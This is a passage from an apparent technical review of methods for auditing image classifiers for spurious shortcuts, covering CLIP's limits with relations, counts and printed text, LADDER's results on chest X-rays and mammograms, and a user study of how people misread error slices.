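The magnitude of the attribute score can't exceed this distance. The limit is 2 for exact opposites ($c = -1$), but only 0.45 when $c = 0.9$. The closer the phrases are, the more the result depends on incidental differences in wording, such as whether "old" and "young" tend to appear with different nouns. Averaging over several wordings of each phrase should help.

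### Relations and counts

CLIP tends to lose track of which attribute belongs to which object, so a query for "a duck to the left of a boat" will probably return pictures of ducks and boats in any arrangement. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried to fix this with NegCLIP, which fine-tunes CLIP on captions with shuffled words to make it more sensitive to word order. *Not Just What's There* lists NegCLIP among the methods that risk damaging what CLIP has already learned.

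A language model can help if the relation appears in the captions. In the artificial dataset where the shortcut was the position of two coloured boxes, Ghosh and colleagues placed the yellow box to the left of the red one in 95% of one class's training images. They used GPT-4o to write captions that described the boxes and their positions. LADDER's language model listed five possible causes. The first was the relative position of the boxes, and the rest included guesses such as small birds and overlapping boxes.

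This was an easy case because the captions covered the right detail. LADDER also tests each hypothesis by comparing images with sentences in the joint space, so CLIP could still fail to distinguish "left of" from "right of" at that step. An object detector avoids this problem because it returns the coordinates of each box, and a short program can then check which box is further left.

The same approach works for counts, since a detector can count the birds in a picture. The hierarchical autoencoder's feature for groups of three suggests that CLIP's embeddings contain some information about number. But one feature doesn't show that a query for "three birds" would reliably exclude pictures of four.

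### Words inside the picture

Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as a brand name or the text on a shop sign. Contrastive training can therefore reward the image encoder for recognising printed text. A query might then match images that contain the printed word instead of the thing it names. For example, a photograph of a forest with the watermark "Ocean Images" could score highly for "ocean".

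Some findings from text queries are ambiguous. For the ImageNet class "stethoscope", Ghosh and colleagues report 95.2% accuracy on images that match "Littmann branding" and 51.3% on the others. The classifier could depend on the printed name of this stethoscope brand or on the shape of its products, or the matching images could just be close-ups in which both are easy to see.

An auditor can run a text-recognition program on the images, cover the words it finds and score the images again. If the "ocean" score drops sharply for the watermarked forest image, the word was causing the high score. The auditor can also run the audited model on the covered images to test whether it depends on the words, but this test needs a control in which equally large areas are covered elsewhere.

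### Medical and satellite images

General encoders learn mostly from everyday photographs, so Ghosh and colleagues replaced CLIP with CXR-CLIP for chest X-rays and Mammo-CLIP for mammograms, each trained for its domain. General captioners are too vague for satellite pictures.

Domain encoders are not always reliable. The middle column of this table shows their accuracies as zero-shot classifiers with simple prompts such as "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax". The right-hand column shows their accuracies after Ghosh and colleagues added attributes that LADDER had found.

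| Dataset | Simple prompts (%) | Prompts with LADDER's attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays | 49.2 | 68.2 |
| RSNA mammograms | 60.2 | 66.0 |
| VinDr mammograms | 90.9 | 92.3 |

An accuracy of 49.2% on two classes is poor, and the negated prompt may be part of the reason. Ghosh and colleagues treat the improvement with the new prompts as evidence that the attributes are meaningful. But LADDER's attributes for pneumothorax include chest tubes, which are the shortcut. If the new prompts mention tubes, average accuracy may have risen because the encoder relied on them, while accuracy fell for patients without tubes.

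The correction experiments give better evidence because they measure accuracy on the patients who lack the shortcut. DFR retrains a classifier's last layer on a balanced set of images and needs human labels for the attribute. LADDER does something similar with its own pseudo-labels. The table below gives accuracies in percent.

| Patients | Ordinary training | DFR, human labels | LADDER, pseudo-labels |
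|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, no chest tube (NIH) | 60.3 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| Cancer, no calcifications (RSNA) | 69.8 | 71.2 | 76.4 |
| Abnormal, no calcifications (VinDr) | 45.6 | 68.1 | 82.5 |

LADDER's pseudo-labels must pick out useful groups of images, because they improve accuracy so much. But LADDER's lead over DFR doesn't show that its labels are better than human ones, since it also corrects several attributes and chooses among the corrected classifiers for each image. Ghosh and colleagues report a spread of 0.0 over three runs for every figure in the table, which is hard to believe for separate training runs and makes the smaller differences difficult to judge.

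LADDER takes its sentences from radiology reports, many of which compare an image with an earlier one. Among the sentences it retrieved for pneumothorax, one mentions little change since a previous study and another mentions a decrease in fluid. A single X-ray can't show a change, so a match must depend on something else in the sentence.

Deciding which attributes are spurious also takes medical knowledge. LADDER's hypotheses for pneumothorax include the size of the collapse, but a large collapse is easier to see. Ghosh and colleagues treat calcifications as a shortcut for breast cancer, but radiologists use some types of calcification as a sign of the disease. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that clinicians review the attributes before anyone corrects a model, and acknowledge that this review is subjective.

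### How people misread a slice

Suppose a detector misses 30% of all giraffes, and it misses 60 of the 200 that are photographed near a fence. That is also 30%, so the detector does no worse near fences than elsewhere. But a program that looks for coherent groups of errors could return 20 of those 60 photographs, and a person who saw only these failures would naturally conclude that fences cause errors.

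Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people draw wrong conclusions like this. They trained a detector on MS-COCO photographs and generated 60 slices of images for five kinds of object, including giraffes, trains and broccoli. A third of the slices came from Domino, a third from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and a third were random samples of errors. Each slice was shown to three of 15 computer science students. Each student saw 12 slices of 20 images and described the group on which they thought the model did badly.

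To check a description, the researchers ranked new images by their CLIP similarity to it and picked up to 40 that actually matched it. They counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than on typical images of the same object. They found enough matching images to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions (%) | Images in the slice that fit the description (average of 20) |
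|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73 | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35 | 8.8 |

Overall, 51% of the descriptions were correct. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The test may also have been lenient, because the typical images were the 100 most similar to "a photo of" the object. These are probably clearer than average, which would make any other group look worse.

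Descriptions that fitted more of the images in a slice were barely more likely to be correct. The rank correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was 0.06. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods cause this by selecting images with errors, as in the giraffe example.

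People also disagreed about what they saw in the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. The three students all gave the same description only 25% of the time, and each gave a different one 30% of the time. They wrote their own descriptions, so the study doesn't show what happens when a program supplies one. A ready-made description would make people agree more, but it might also stop them from noticing other explanations.

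The name of a feature also doesn't show whether the feature helps or hurts the model. For the ImageNet class "horizontal bar", B2T and LADDER both report "playground", but B2T found it where zero-shot CLIP fails, and LADDER found it where an ImageNet-trained classifier succeeds (82.7% accuracy on images that match, 61.4% on the rest). Both can be true, because the classifier learned from photographs where horizontal bars often appear in playgrounds, while CLIP associates playgrounds with swings. Someone who saw only "playground" in a list wouldn't know whether the model does worse on images with playgrounds or without them.

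Automated lists can also contain mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues list "black ant" and "yellow flower" among the attributes that affect accuracy on horizontal bars. The accuracies in these rows are within a point of those they report for the class "ant", so the rows are probably a copying error. Each row shows an accuracy gap of at least 7 points, so a reader who saw only the numbers would have no reason to doubt it.

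Several students in the study by Johnson and colleagues asked to see more images than the 20 in the slice. Text queries are a good way to find them. The auditor types the description, retrieves new matching images, checks them by eye and measures the model's accuracy on all of them. Johnson and colleagues also suggest searching for images that contradict the description. For the giraffes, the 140 photographs near fences that the detector handled correctly would show that the fence was not the problem.
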